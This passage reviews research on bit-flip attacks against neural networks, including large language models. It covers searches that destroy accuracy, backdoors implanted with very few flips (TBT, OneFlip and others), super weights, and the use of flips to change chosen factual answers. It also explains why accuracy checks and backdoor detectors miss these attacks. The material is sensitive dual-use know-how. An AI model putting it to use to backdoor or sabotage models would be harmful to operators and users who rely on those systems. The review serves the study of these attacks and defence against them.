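Choosing which bit to flip makes the outcome far more certain. In Levy and colleagues' tests, a single flip chosen by gradient cut the larger network's accuracy by 82% of its original value. They saw no need to rank the bits again after each flip, because once one weight becomes enormous, the gradients of the other weights fall to zero. Searching layer by layer didn't help either. Repeating the search matters most when each flip makes only a limited change, as in quantised models.

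Flipping the signs of a few weights can also break a floating-point model. Sign flips leave the weights' magnitudes unchanged, so a check for unusually large weights wouldn't detect them. Galil and colleagues found that 100,000 random sign flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy in many networks. But two chosen flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8% of its original value, and ten chosen flips cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of 48 ImageNet models.

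Hong and colleagues concluded that sign flips can't do severe damage, because they change a typical weight by no more than two. But in their ImageNet networks they tested only the top exponent bit, so they could not have found the few sign bits that do severe damage when flipped. The size of a typical change is a good guide to the damage from a random flip, but not from the worst one.

Galil and colleagues found these bits without running the network. Reversing the sign of a weight *w* changes it by −2*w*, so the second-order estimate of the damage is

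½ × *h* × (2*w*)² = 2*hw*²,

which is four times the saliency that Le Cun and colleagues used for pruning. If the curvature *h* is similar throughout a layer, the largest weights are the most dangerous. This assumption is crude, but it was good enough once the researchers considered only weights in the first ten layers and flipped no more than one per filter, to prevent the flips from cancelling out.

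### Why early layers matter

Rakin and colleagues attribute the damage to noise that grows as it passes through the network. An error in an early layer changes the input to the next layer, which multiplies that change by its own weights and passes the result on. To test this, they attacked VGG-16, a network with no connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10. Twenty bit flips in the first layer alone reduced its accuracy to 10.06%, about chance, while twenty in the last layer alone left it at 84.61%. When the search could choose any layer, nine of the 15 flips needed were in the first six layers.

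A weight in the first layer also belongs to a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so one flip affects the whole picture, whereas a weight in the last layer affects the score of only one class. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the growth of noise, and both probably contribute.

Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation may be too simple for other architectures. In residual networks, which have skip connections that carry signals around layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across the layers. The early layers of these networks can still be vulnerable, since Galil and colleagues' two flips in ResNet-50 were both in early layers. If many layers contain a sufficiently harmful bit, a search may spread its flips even though flips in the early layers alone would be enough.

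The best evidence for targeting early layers comes from ShuffleNetV2, an image network whose largest weights are mostly in its later layers. Reversing the signs of its five largest weights cut accuracy by 0.4% of its original value, while one flip within the first ten layers cut it by 94%. Galil and colleagues found the same tendency across their ImageNet models but did not prove that early layers are always the best target. In the robot models that Gao and colleagues attacked, the damaging bits were concentrated in a few of the layers that generate actions, which normally come at the end. A defender who can protect only part of a model would do better to measure how sensitive each layer is than to assume that the first ones matter most.

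### How much the attacker needs to know

Progressive bit search requires a white-box attacker who knows every weight and has a sample of suitable images, 256 in the ImageNet tests. The images are easy to replace. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the weights and architecture but has no training or test data. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the signals they received during training. Ghavami and colleagues adjusted random noise until it produced signals with a similar average and spread and the network assigned it the labels they had chosen. They then used these synthetic images in the ordinary search.

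Four flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, accuracy averaged over five trials was 3.6% when the attack used synthetic images and 3.9% when it used real ones. Synthetic images worked less well in other tests. With them, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 still had an accuracy of 24.3% after 30 flips, compared with 11.5% with real images. Keeping the data private may therefore force the attacker to make some extra flips, but it won't stop the attack. The sign flips in Galil and colleagues' experiments needed no images.

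Keeping the weights private seems more promising, since attackers need them to calculate gradients, but an attacker who recovers only some of the weights can still do damage. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses partial weights and no data. It ranks filters by the size of their weights instead of using gradients. With 80% of the weights of MobileNetV2, a small network, 20 flips reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.84% to about 9%. With 60% of the weights, 20 flips left accuracy at about 50%, and 100 flips reduced it to about 8%.

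The ordinary gradient search did far worse with incomplete information. Even when it had 90% of ResNet-50's weights, 100 flips lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. This result makes secrecy look more effective than it is, because Ghavami and colleagues filled in the missing bits differently for the two methods. For their own method, they chose bits that made each weight as close to zero as possible, a sensible guess because most weights are small. For the gradient search, they chose bits at random. About half of the missing sign bits would then be wrong, and each wrong one moves an 8-bit weight by 128 steps. The search was therefore calculating gradients for a badly damaged copy of the model, and it might have worked with a better guess.

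Abumandour and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the architecture, without access to weights, gradients or data. Their attack relies on the few small groups of numbers that an 8-bit quantised network keeps at higher precision, which earlier work had mostly ignored. These include the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In the networks they tested, each bias is a 32-bit integer, so flipping one of its high bits can change it enormously. The network then clips the layer's output to the 8-bit range, which leaves one whole channel stuck at the limit of that range for every input.

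Flipping a bit in a typical group of biases changed the network's final scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as flipping one in a typical group of 8-bit weights, measured by the average squared change. Random flips rarely reveal this difference because most land in the 8-bit weights, which contain 90.3% to 99.8% of the bits. When Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits anywhere in a model, the median accuracy of five of their six image and speech networks hardly changed. When they chose random bits from only the high-precision groups, at least 89.8% of runs on each network reached chance accuracy within 32 flips. ResNet-50 was the hardest to break, requiring a median of 14 flips in successful runs.

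All these counts assume that the attacker can flip any bit. DeepHammer, a version of progressive bit search for real memory, can use only the bits that can be flipped in a particular chip. Still, an attack that can use any bit in a group depends much less on the chip than one that needs an exact bit.

These results seriously weaken any defence that relies on keeping the weights secret. Encrypting or withholding the model file doesn't hide the architecture, which is often public, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the model's answers if it isn't. Regularly changing the weights doesn't help much either. Abumandour and colleagues kept training their networks for 50 passes through the data while flipping up to four bits per pass. The training repaired some of the damage, but ResNet-18's average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16.4%, and ResNet-50's fell from 96.1% to 24.6%. A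 list of bits from a gradient search would have gone out of date during this training, but the location of the biases stayed the same.

Even when a model's weights are secret, an attacker may know some of them, because developers often take a public model, keep its early layers unchanged and train only the rest for a new task. Hong and colleagues built classifiers for traffic signs and flowers this way, keeping ten layers of a public network. Every vulnerable weight in the unchanged layers of the public model was also vulnerable in the new classifier, so an attacker could find these weights by studying the public model.

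Secrecy probably still helps against more selective attacks, because changing particular answers while leaving the rest intact requires much more information about what the weights do. The methods that work with missing data or weights were all designed to destroy accuracy. Given the bias result, defenders could start by keeping exact copies of the high-precision numbers or checking them frequently. This would add little overhead, since it would cover less than a tenth of the bits in any of the six networks.

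## Implanting a backdoor by changing few weights

Rakin and colleagues designed progressive bit search to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs as much as possible, so it can't implant a backdoor. A backdoor has to preserve that accuracy and send triggered inputs to the attacker's chosen output.

Attackers write both requirements into a single loss and try to make it as small as possible. With ℓ for the loss on one input, it is

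average of ℓ(*f*(*x*; *w′*), *y*) + λ × average of ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ; *w′*), *t*).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is small when the network produces the attacker's output *t* for triggered inputs, and λ sets how much the second term counts. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) minimises a loss of this form under a fixed limit on the number of flipped bits.

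### Why the two gradients pick different weights

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In a trained model, the average gradient of the ordinary loss is near zero, so at the start the combined gradient comes almost entirely from the triggered inputs.

Suppose the attacker's chosen output is "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, so the gradient at the dog score is −0.99. Each last-layer weight feeding that score then has a gradient of −0.99 times the signal it receives. One weight receives a signal of 1 on every photograph, so its gradient is −0.99. Another receives 2 on triggered photographs and 0 on ordinary ones, so its gradient on triggered photographs is −1.98.

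The second weight is ideal for a backdoor, although a search for ways to break the model would never select it. Raising it by 4 adds 8 to the dog score of every triggered photograph and leaves the dog scores of the others unchanged. Raising the first weight by 8 adds 8 to the dog score of every photograph, triggered or not, so the model would classify nearly everything as a dog.

The starting gradients don't show this harm to ordinary inputs, so attackers recalculate them while adjusting the weights, which lets the first term correct harmful changes. Some loss of clean accuracy is still usual, because real networks rarely have a neuron that responds only to the trigger.

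### Masked retraining

Costales and colleagues call their method masked retraining. They compute each weight's average gradient on a mix of ordinary inputs and relabelled copies with the trigger added, then select the weights whose average gradients are largest in absolute value. For three classifiers they copied 20% of the data, which amounts to setting λ to 0.2, and for a model that steers a car they copied 50%. They then resume training on the mixed data, using a mask to set the gradient of every unselected weight to zero so that only the selected weights change.

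The attacker can select weights scattered anywhere in a layer or a contiguous block. Selecting scattered weights lets the attacker choose those with the largest gradients. A block has to include some less useful weights, but the attacker can overwrite it all at once.

The table gives the results for blocks of up to 100 weights in every layer.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
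|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF detector | 107,400 | 96.54%, 95.73% | 54.07%, 97.26% |
| Handwritten digit classifier | 3.3 million | 99.24%, 98.24% | 8.93%, 98.60% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph classifier | 45.9 million | 95.01%, 92.94% | 9.89%, 96.96% |
| Steering model | 2.1 million | 98.05%, 99.98% | 33.16%, 99.93% |

The success rates for the PDF and steering models start high because the models already gave the attacker's intended answer for many triggered inputs. The steering figures are also coarse, since any angle within 30 degrees of the target counted as correct. Clean accuracy rose in the steering model because the original was not fully trained, and retraining on clean data alone also improved it. An operator checking only for a drop in accuracy would therefore have missed the attack.

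Changing one block of ten weights in the first layer of the PDF detector gave a success rate of 93.02%, with clean accuracy at 95.50%. The digit classifier needed more changes: blocks of 100 weights in the first and last layers together gave a success rate of 98.85%, while the same number in the first layer and either middle layer gave a lower rate. This may be because the first layer receives the trigger directly and the last layer produces the scores.

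No single layer of the CIFAR-10 network looked sufficient, so Costales and colleagues chose four, partly from short trial runs and partly by educated guess. They changed 250 weights in each layer, for a total of 1,000 (about 0.002% of the network), and compared three ways of selecting the weights.

| Selection of the 1,000 weights | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, largest gradients | 92.15% | 92.79% |
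| Contiguous blocks, largest gradients | 91.04% | 90.84% |
| Contiguous blocks, random | 89.00% | 82.48% |

Clean accuracy was 95.01% before the change. By the paper's standard, an attack is effective if it lowers clean accuracy by at most five points and succeeds more than 90% of the time. The random blocks failed both criteria, and the other two selections met them. Choosing the blocks by gradient added 8.4 points to the success rate and 2.0 points to clean accuracy.

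But even the random blocks raised the success rate from under 10% to 82%. Most of the backdoor's strength came from retraining, which can use almost any weights in suitable layers. A defender who could lock the 1,000 highest-ranked weights would probably weaken the attack without preventing it, because the attacker could retrain others. The comparison covered only one network, with one result per method. It also didn't test weights scattered at random, so it can't show whether scattered selection's small lead comes from better gradients or from spreading the changes out.

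The attack doesn't need much data. With 1% of the training set, about 500 images, the CIFAR-10 network reached a success rate of 93.48% and a clean accuracy of 91.34%. The digit classifier and the steering model also met the standard, while the PDF detector narrowly missed it with a success rate of 89.37%. However, these tests allowed up to 1,000 changed weights in every layer, or as many as 32,000 in the CIFAR-10 network, so they don't show that so little data would be enough for the 1,000-weight version.

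### Fitting the trigger to the weights

Costales and colleagues counted changed weights, which makes sense for an attacker who can write any value. An attacker who can only flip bits has to count changed bits instead. Ordinary retraining is inefficient by that measure because a slight change to a floating-point weight can alter many of its fraction bits.

*TBT*, short for Targeted Bit Trojan, reduced the number of bits an attacker must change by working on 8-bit models and altering only the last layer. It changes weights in memory, whereas some earlier proposals built the backdoor into extra circuitry. *TBT* uses gradients to rank the weights that feed the target class and keeps the top few. It then designs a trigger that makes the neurons behind those weights produce large outputs, and retrains the weights on the combined loss. This reverses the order used by Costales and colleagues, who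 chose the trigger first and then found weights to suit it. Because the trigger is designed to produce large outputs from those neurons, fewer changes to memory are needed. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), most attacks on deployed models have also ranked neurons by gradient and corrupted the last layer.

In its best-known result, *TBT* reports a 91.93% success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 after flipping 84 of 88 million bits. Clean accuracy fell from about 91.9% to 82.28%, so a routine accuracy check would expose the tampering. With 413 flips, clean accuracy was 89.09% and the success rate was 93.23%. Nearly doubling the flips to 803 raised the success rate to 95.62% but left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

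The outcome also depended heavily on the target class. With the same trigger size and position, clean accuracy after the attack ranged from 80.89% to 91.68% and the success rate from 80.82% to 99.20%. Moving the trigger to another corner raised the worst class's clean accuracy to 87.91% and its success rate to 96.41%. On a set of street-number photographs, the attack reduced a VGG-16 network's clean accuracy from 99.56% to 73.87% and had a success rate of only 73.81%.

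*ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) progressively identifies the bits to flip instead of retraining weights and counting the bits that changed. For a quantised ResNet-18, it reports success rates above 94% with 12 flips on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, which it puts at 28 to 34 times fewer than earlier work needed. The larger figure fits the 413-flip version of *TBT*, since 413 divided by 12 is about 34. Compared with the 84-flip version, the reduction would be only sevenfold. The comparison is at equal success rates, so it doesn't show how much each attack reduces clean accuracy.

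### What an attacker gives up for fewer flips

Bai and colleagues adjust the bits and the trigger together. On ImageNet, their attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 flipped 3.4 bits on average and succeeded 95.63% of the time, while clean accuracy fell only from 69.50% to 69.45%. In their test of *TBT* on the same network, the attack required 605 flips and reduced accuracy to 65.99%. VGG-16, a much wider network, was harder to attack and required 165 flips on average.

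Their most useful experiment varied the trigger size on an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with an initial accuracy of 92.16%. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the figures are averages over ten target classes.

| Trigger size in pixels | Share of the image | Flips | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 14.9 | 51.84% | 95.02% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 9.6 | 75.40% | 95.18% |
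| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 4.3 | 88.82% | 95.67% |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 1.5 | 91.43% | 98.61% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 0.1 | 92.15% | 99.99% |

With the smallest trigger, the attack ruins the model's accuracy on clean images. With the largest, which covers a quarter of the picture, it usually needs no flips because the trigger alone fools the unmodified network. The weights then contain no backdoor, so no memory check could detect the attack. A flip count is therefore hard to interpret without the trigger size and the loss of clean accuracy.

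In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues point out that the large, noticeable patches used as triggers in earlier attacks are easy for people and machines to spot, and propose a much fainter trigger. A visible patch would probably matter to an attacker whose images are checked by a human reviewer, though it may not matter to one who controls a camera's view.

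Bai, Wu and colleagues also tested two ways of building a model that is harder to attack. Doubling the width of the ImageNet network raised the average number of flips the attack needed from 3.4 to 11, but clean accuracy after the attack stayed within half a point of its original value. Piece-wise clustering, a training method that discourages weights close to zero, raised the average to 63.6 flips, and the attack then reduced clean accuracy by nearly seven points, enough for an operator to notice. But the training method itself lowered the model's accuracy from 69.50% to 63.62%, a large loss for a defence that the attack still overcame with a success rate of 99.94%.

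### One flip

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed in 32-bit floating-point models to one. Methods designed for 8-bit weights do poorly in this format. When Li and colleagues adapted *TBT* to it, the attack needed about 2,050 flips on a CIFAR-10 network.

The OneFlip attack changes one weight between a neuron in the last hidden layer and the score of the target class. In the paper's example, flipping one exponent bit doubles the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, which adds 15 to the target's score. The neuron also feeds every other class, but through smaller weights, so the target's score rises the most. On ordinary images, the neuron's output stays low and the larger weight makes little difference.

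The attack flips one of the lower exponent bits, which can raise a suitable positive weight to between 1 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit would be useless for this purpose, because even a weak signal from the neuron would outweigh every other score.

In OneFlip, Li and colleagues select candidate weights by their bit pattern rather than by gradient, test each on ordinary images, and reject any whose flip lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%. They use gradients only to design the trigger. They found 789 suitable weights among the 5,120 in the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network, with at least 69 for each class. A defender therefore can't prevent this attack by guarding a short list of high-gradient weights, but guarding the whole last layer would cover it, and in this network that layer's weights take up only about 20 kilobytes.

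The next table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues used ResNet-20, a smaller network, and the others used ResNet-18.

| Attack | Format | Flips | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TBT*, smaller version | 8-bit integer | 84 | 91.9%, 82.28% | 91.93% |
| *TBT*, larger version | 8-bit integer | 413 | 91.9%, 89.09% | 93.23% |
| Bai and colleagues | 8-bit integer | 4.5 on average | 92.16%, 88.09% | 96.06% |
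| Li and colleagues | FP32 | 1 | 87.45%, 87.44% | 99.96% |

The last network started out less accurate than the others, but Li and colleagues got almost the same result with a version that had 94.46% accuracy. Across the four models in their main test, including a vision transformer for ImageNet, the attack's success rate averaged 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Without the flip, the trigger succeeded on 14.26% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.65% of ImageNet images, so the backdoor needs the changed weight.

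The method keeps only combinations of weight and trigger that worked on all of the attacker's test images, so the near-perfect averages are for the attacks that passed this selection. An attacker with fewer combinations to choose from might do worse.

The attack also requires white-box access to the model and some ordinary images (1,024 in these tests). The attacker's program must run on the same physical machine as the model, and the memory must contain a cell that can flip the right bit in the right direction. After the flip, the attacker still has to get inputs containing the trigger to the model. Li and colleagues demonstrated the flip on two machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but they consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models confidential and sharing a machine with the target may be difficult.

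Keeping a model's details secret might not fully protect it, because *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, describes a run-time backdoor attack on "gray-box" models, which the attacker knows only in part. Updating the weights helps, but it's unclear how much. After Li and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network further, the average success rate over all their combinations fell to about 13%, close to chance, but the best combination still succeeded more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can't see the new weights wouldn't know in advance which combination that is.

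A single bit flip can also backdoor a quantised model. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report an average success rate of 98.9% with one flip in quantised image models, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

### What a detector can still find

Flipping one bit in a 32-bit ResNet-18 changes one of about 370 million bits. Whether an accuracy test can detect the change depends on the attack. On 10,000 new images, a measured accuracy of 95% varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance. The 1,000-weight patch of Costales and colleagues lowered accuracy by nearly three points, which such a test would show clearly, and the 84-flip version of *TBT* lowered it by almost ten. OneFlip lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, which is too little for any ordinary accuracy test to distinguish from noise.

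Summary statistics of the weights are hardly more useful. Raising one weight from 0.75 to 1.5 in a layer of 5,120 weights moves the layer's average by only 0.00015. The largest value is a better clue, because trained weights usually lie between −1 and 1 and OneFlip raises the weight it changes above 1. That could stand out in a layer that had no such weight before, but an analyst without a record of the original can't tell whether the value came from training or from a flip. In an 8-bit model this clue disappears, because every value that can be stored is within the normal range. An exact comparison with the original weights avoids the problem, because it detects even one changed bit.

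*TBT* and the paper by Li and colleagues both call their attacks practically immune to existing backdoor detectors, which typically try to reconstruct a trigger for each class and look for one that is suspiciously small. Both claims rest mainly on timing, because operators usually run these detectors before deployment and the attacks change the weights afterward. Neither paper tests whether such a detector would find the backdoor in the altered model. STRIP is a different kind of check that examines inputs while the model runs.

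Li and colleagues concede that operators could repeat the tests during service, but argue that frequent checks add overhead and that an attacker could flip the bit between two checks. The overhead is a fair objection, but the gap between checks is a weaker one because the flipped bit normally stays in memory until the model reloads. Unless the attacker flips it back, the next exact check of the weights will find it, so the attacker gains only the time until then.

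## Influential weights in large language models

Even a small modern language model has several billion weights, compared with ResNet-18's 11.7 million. A single weight can still matter greatly, even in a language model that usually tolerates random damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence against bit flips, describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a very small language model with 8-bit weights. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, which gave roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 it failed catastrophically, and further tests found individual bits that could cause such a failure alone.

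### One weight in seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a weight in Llama-7B, one of about seven billion, that makes the model produce gibberish when set to zero. They call it a super weight and measured its effect partly by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
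|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Guessing would score about 29% on this mix of tasks. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than the super weight, lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

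The super weight's influence comes from an unusually large activation (activations are the numbers that a network computes while processing an input). Each layer of a language model contains a block that expands the signal into a larger set of numbers and then compresses it with a matrix called the down projection. Each output of that matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. The super weight and its input are both very large, so their product dominates the sum. Skip connections carry the result, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, through all the later layers. The super activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt, and removing the super weight shrinks it by 75%.

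To test how much of the damage comes from losing the activation, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. Two of the seven task scores in this test match the original model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error, and the other five recovered only about 31% of their loss. Either way, most of the loss remained, so the weight must also affect the model in some other way.

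Removing the super weight makes the model more likely to predict common words that carry little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the super weight was removed, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

In an 8-bit model, a single bit flip can have almost the same effect as setting a large weight to zero. For example, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 120 changes it to −8.

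Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six. All are in down projections, mostly in early layers, though one is in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. In two models, the super weights stayed in the same places after further training to follow instructions.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models using the published positions, and all five collapsed. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so this kind of test can badly understate the damage.

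They then removed the two largest down-projection weights from each of five other models and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon doesn't apply to all language models, but the five models may have super weights that this test missed, because it selected weights by size and Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight needn't be the largest.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the most influential weights, keeping the rest fixed. Training 4,096 of them in OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy from 60.65% to 26.30%, about chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in down projections instead raised it to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once. Weights that easily break a model when changed may therefore be a poor choice for training new behaviour.

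### Breaking a language model with a few flips

*SBFA* (2025) reports that one flipped bit can reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero. The method multiplies the size of each weight's gradient by the largest change that a permitted flip could make, which gives the first-order estimate of the change in loss, ignoring its sign. It permits only flips that keep the weight within the range of values in its layer, because an enormous value might crash the program. A simple range check would therefore miss these flips.

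*SBFA* also found critical bits in many layers and several types of parameter, so guarding only a handful of super weights would leave most of those bits unprotected.

Calculating gradients for a large model takes a lot of memory. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that a model with eight billion weights needs about 68 GB. Their attack needs about half as much because it uses no gradients. It picks the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, then ranks the weights in that layer by their size multiplied by the size of the activations they receive. In Llama-2-7B it picks the second layer, where Yu and colleagues found that model's only super weight, so the two methods may be detecting the same thing.

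The next table gives results from both attacks. The *SBFA* figures come from a comparison in *TFL*, which is by the same researchers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and random guessing scores about 25%.

| Attack | Model and format | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SBFA* | Llama-3.1-8B, BF16 or 8-bit | 1 | 0% on reading, arithmetic and trivia tests |
| *SBFA* | Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | 1 | 1% on reading, 0% on arithmetic, 29% on trivia |
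| *SBFA* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, BF16 | 2 | 0% on all three |
| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4-bit | 1 | MMLU from 39.5% to 23.5% |
| Almalky and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B, 4-bit | 3 | MMLU from 41.4% to 24.7% |
| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, 4-bit | 12 | MMLU from 50.1% to 23.7% |
| Almalky and colleagues | Mistral-7B v0.3, 4-bit | 24 | MMLU from 56.9% to 22.9% |

These counts are no higher than those for image classifiers, although the models have hundreds of times as many weights. The counts also depend on how well each search works. The attack on Mistral-7B v0.3 took 24 flips, yet removing one weight from version 0.1 raised its perplexity too high for Subramanian and colleagues to calculate. The versions and formats differ, but a better search might well find an attack that takes fewer flips.

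Almalky and colleagues say their attack needs no knowledge of the victim's weights, because the attacker can search a public model with the same architecture. But in their main experiments, they vary the test questions and attack the same models they searched. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of the claim in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They chose bits in public language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in models that answer questions about images. These image models were built on the same language models, but their weights could differ. Flipping any one of the 64 most effective bits from Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in all three image models based on it. Hong and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers built on a public network, but there the shared layers were unchanged.

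*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claims. It studies GGUF files, a common format for sharing quantised language models, and reports that flipping a single bit can make a model give false, illogical or harmful answers. Average accuracy was 5.2% after flips in one group of chosen bits and 57.3% after flips in random bits. But the paper also describes each group as undergoing "500-bit flip units", so it isn't clear that each result comes from one flip. It gives the success rate of its physical attack as 100% in one place and 96% to 98% in others.

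Other groups' results make it plausible that one bit flip can ruin a small quantised model, but the claim that one flip can reliably make a model malicious needs independent confirmation.

Yan and colleagues also found that larger models withstand heavy damage better. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion still had 58.4%. This doesn't show that larger models resist well-chosen flips, and the models in the *SBFA* comparison had at most 14 billion weights. Few-flip attacks on the largest commercial models were not tested in this work.

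Some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A bit flip in a rarely used expert could therefore do less damage. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts play a pivotal role, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets the router layers, which choose between experts, to make a model generate text without stopping.

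### Which search finds the right weights

Wang and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which bits to flip in three public models. They flipped each method's top 64 bits one at a time in 8-bit weights, restoring the model after each test. Two of the methods extend the sign-flip attack of Galil and colleagues. The other three are the activation method from *Invisible Hands*, the progressive bit search of Rakin and colleagues, and AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies promising sets of weights. The table shows how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000.

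| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, no data or test run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign flips, one run on random input | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight size times activation size | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61 | 0 | 48 |

No method was best on every model. The activation method found exactly one catastrophic bit in each of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and Yu and colleagues list one super weight for each. The matching counts could be a coincidence, since Wang and colleagues don't identify the weights. If they aren't, the activation method finds super weights but misses most other influential weights.

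The comparison is hard on methods designed to choose several flips together, such as progressive bit search, whose later choices may do little alone.

On Llama-2-7B, 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips cut MMLU accuracy by less than half. A cut of that size could still be severe, because the model started at 47.1%, and even a fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing, is a cut of only 47%.

Gradients work better when the score also includes the size of the change. *TFL*, which tries to change chosen answers, compared its score with the size of the gradient alone. The first flip chosen by gradient alone produced a value so large that the program failed. After the researchers excluded flips of that kind, the gradient ranking needed 8, 20 and 41 flips in three models, while the full score needed 4, 7 and 13.

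### Finding a fact and editing it

Gradients and activation sizes identify weights that matter for a chosen loss or for the signal as a whole. Causal tracing is used to look for the part of a model that retrieves a particular fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and ROME, a method for editing facts in a model.

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run records the activations while the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one of the recorded activations, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Repeating the third run for each layer and word shows which activations restore the most probability.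 Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

ROME then edits the down projection in one of those layers so that the model gives a new answer about the subject. It adds a rank-one matrix, made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, which generally changes nearly all of the projection's millions of weights, usually by small amounts. An attacker who can write freely to memory could make such a change, but one limited to a few bit flips could not.

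Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating a fact by tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit to change it. Edits often worked well in layers where restoring the signal had little effect. Under one of the other definitions of an edit they tried, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

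Tracing tests whether restoring a signal at a given point is enough to recover an answer, while editing tests whether changing the weights there can override it. The two can give different results because a later layer can override a fact that an earlier one recalled.

Later researchers disagree about how widely this result applies. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the method of locating facts is at fault. They edited the components that look facts up, identified through a more detailed study of the model's internal steps, and their edits held up better when questions took a different form. By contrast, Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. The two findings are compatible, because location may affect how robust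 an edit is even if edits can succeed at many locations.

Defenders can't use a map of where a model recalls a fact as a list of the weights to guard, because an attacker may be able to change the answer by altering weights elsewhere.

### Changing selected answers

*TFL* shows that bit flips can change a model's answers to chosen questions without editing a whole weight matrix. The attack uses a loss that rewards the attacker's false answer, and it selects among candidate flips with an added penalty for damage on unrelated text or questions. The main experiments targeted the questions of who was the first president of the United States and which mountain is the highest in the world. Three models with 8 to 14 billion weights gave the chosen false answers to both after 3 to 14 flips.

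The number of flips depends heavily on how plausible the false answer is. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, took one flip, while making it name "Sakiko" took eight. When both false answers were implausible, the attack needed 32 flips and did more damage to other tasks.

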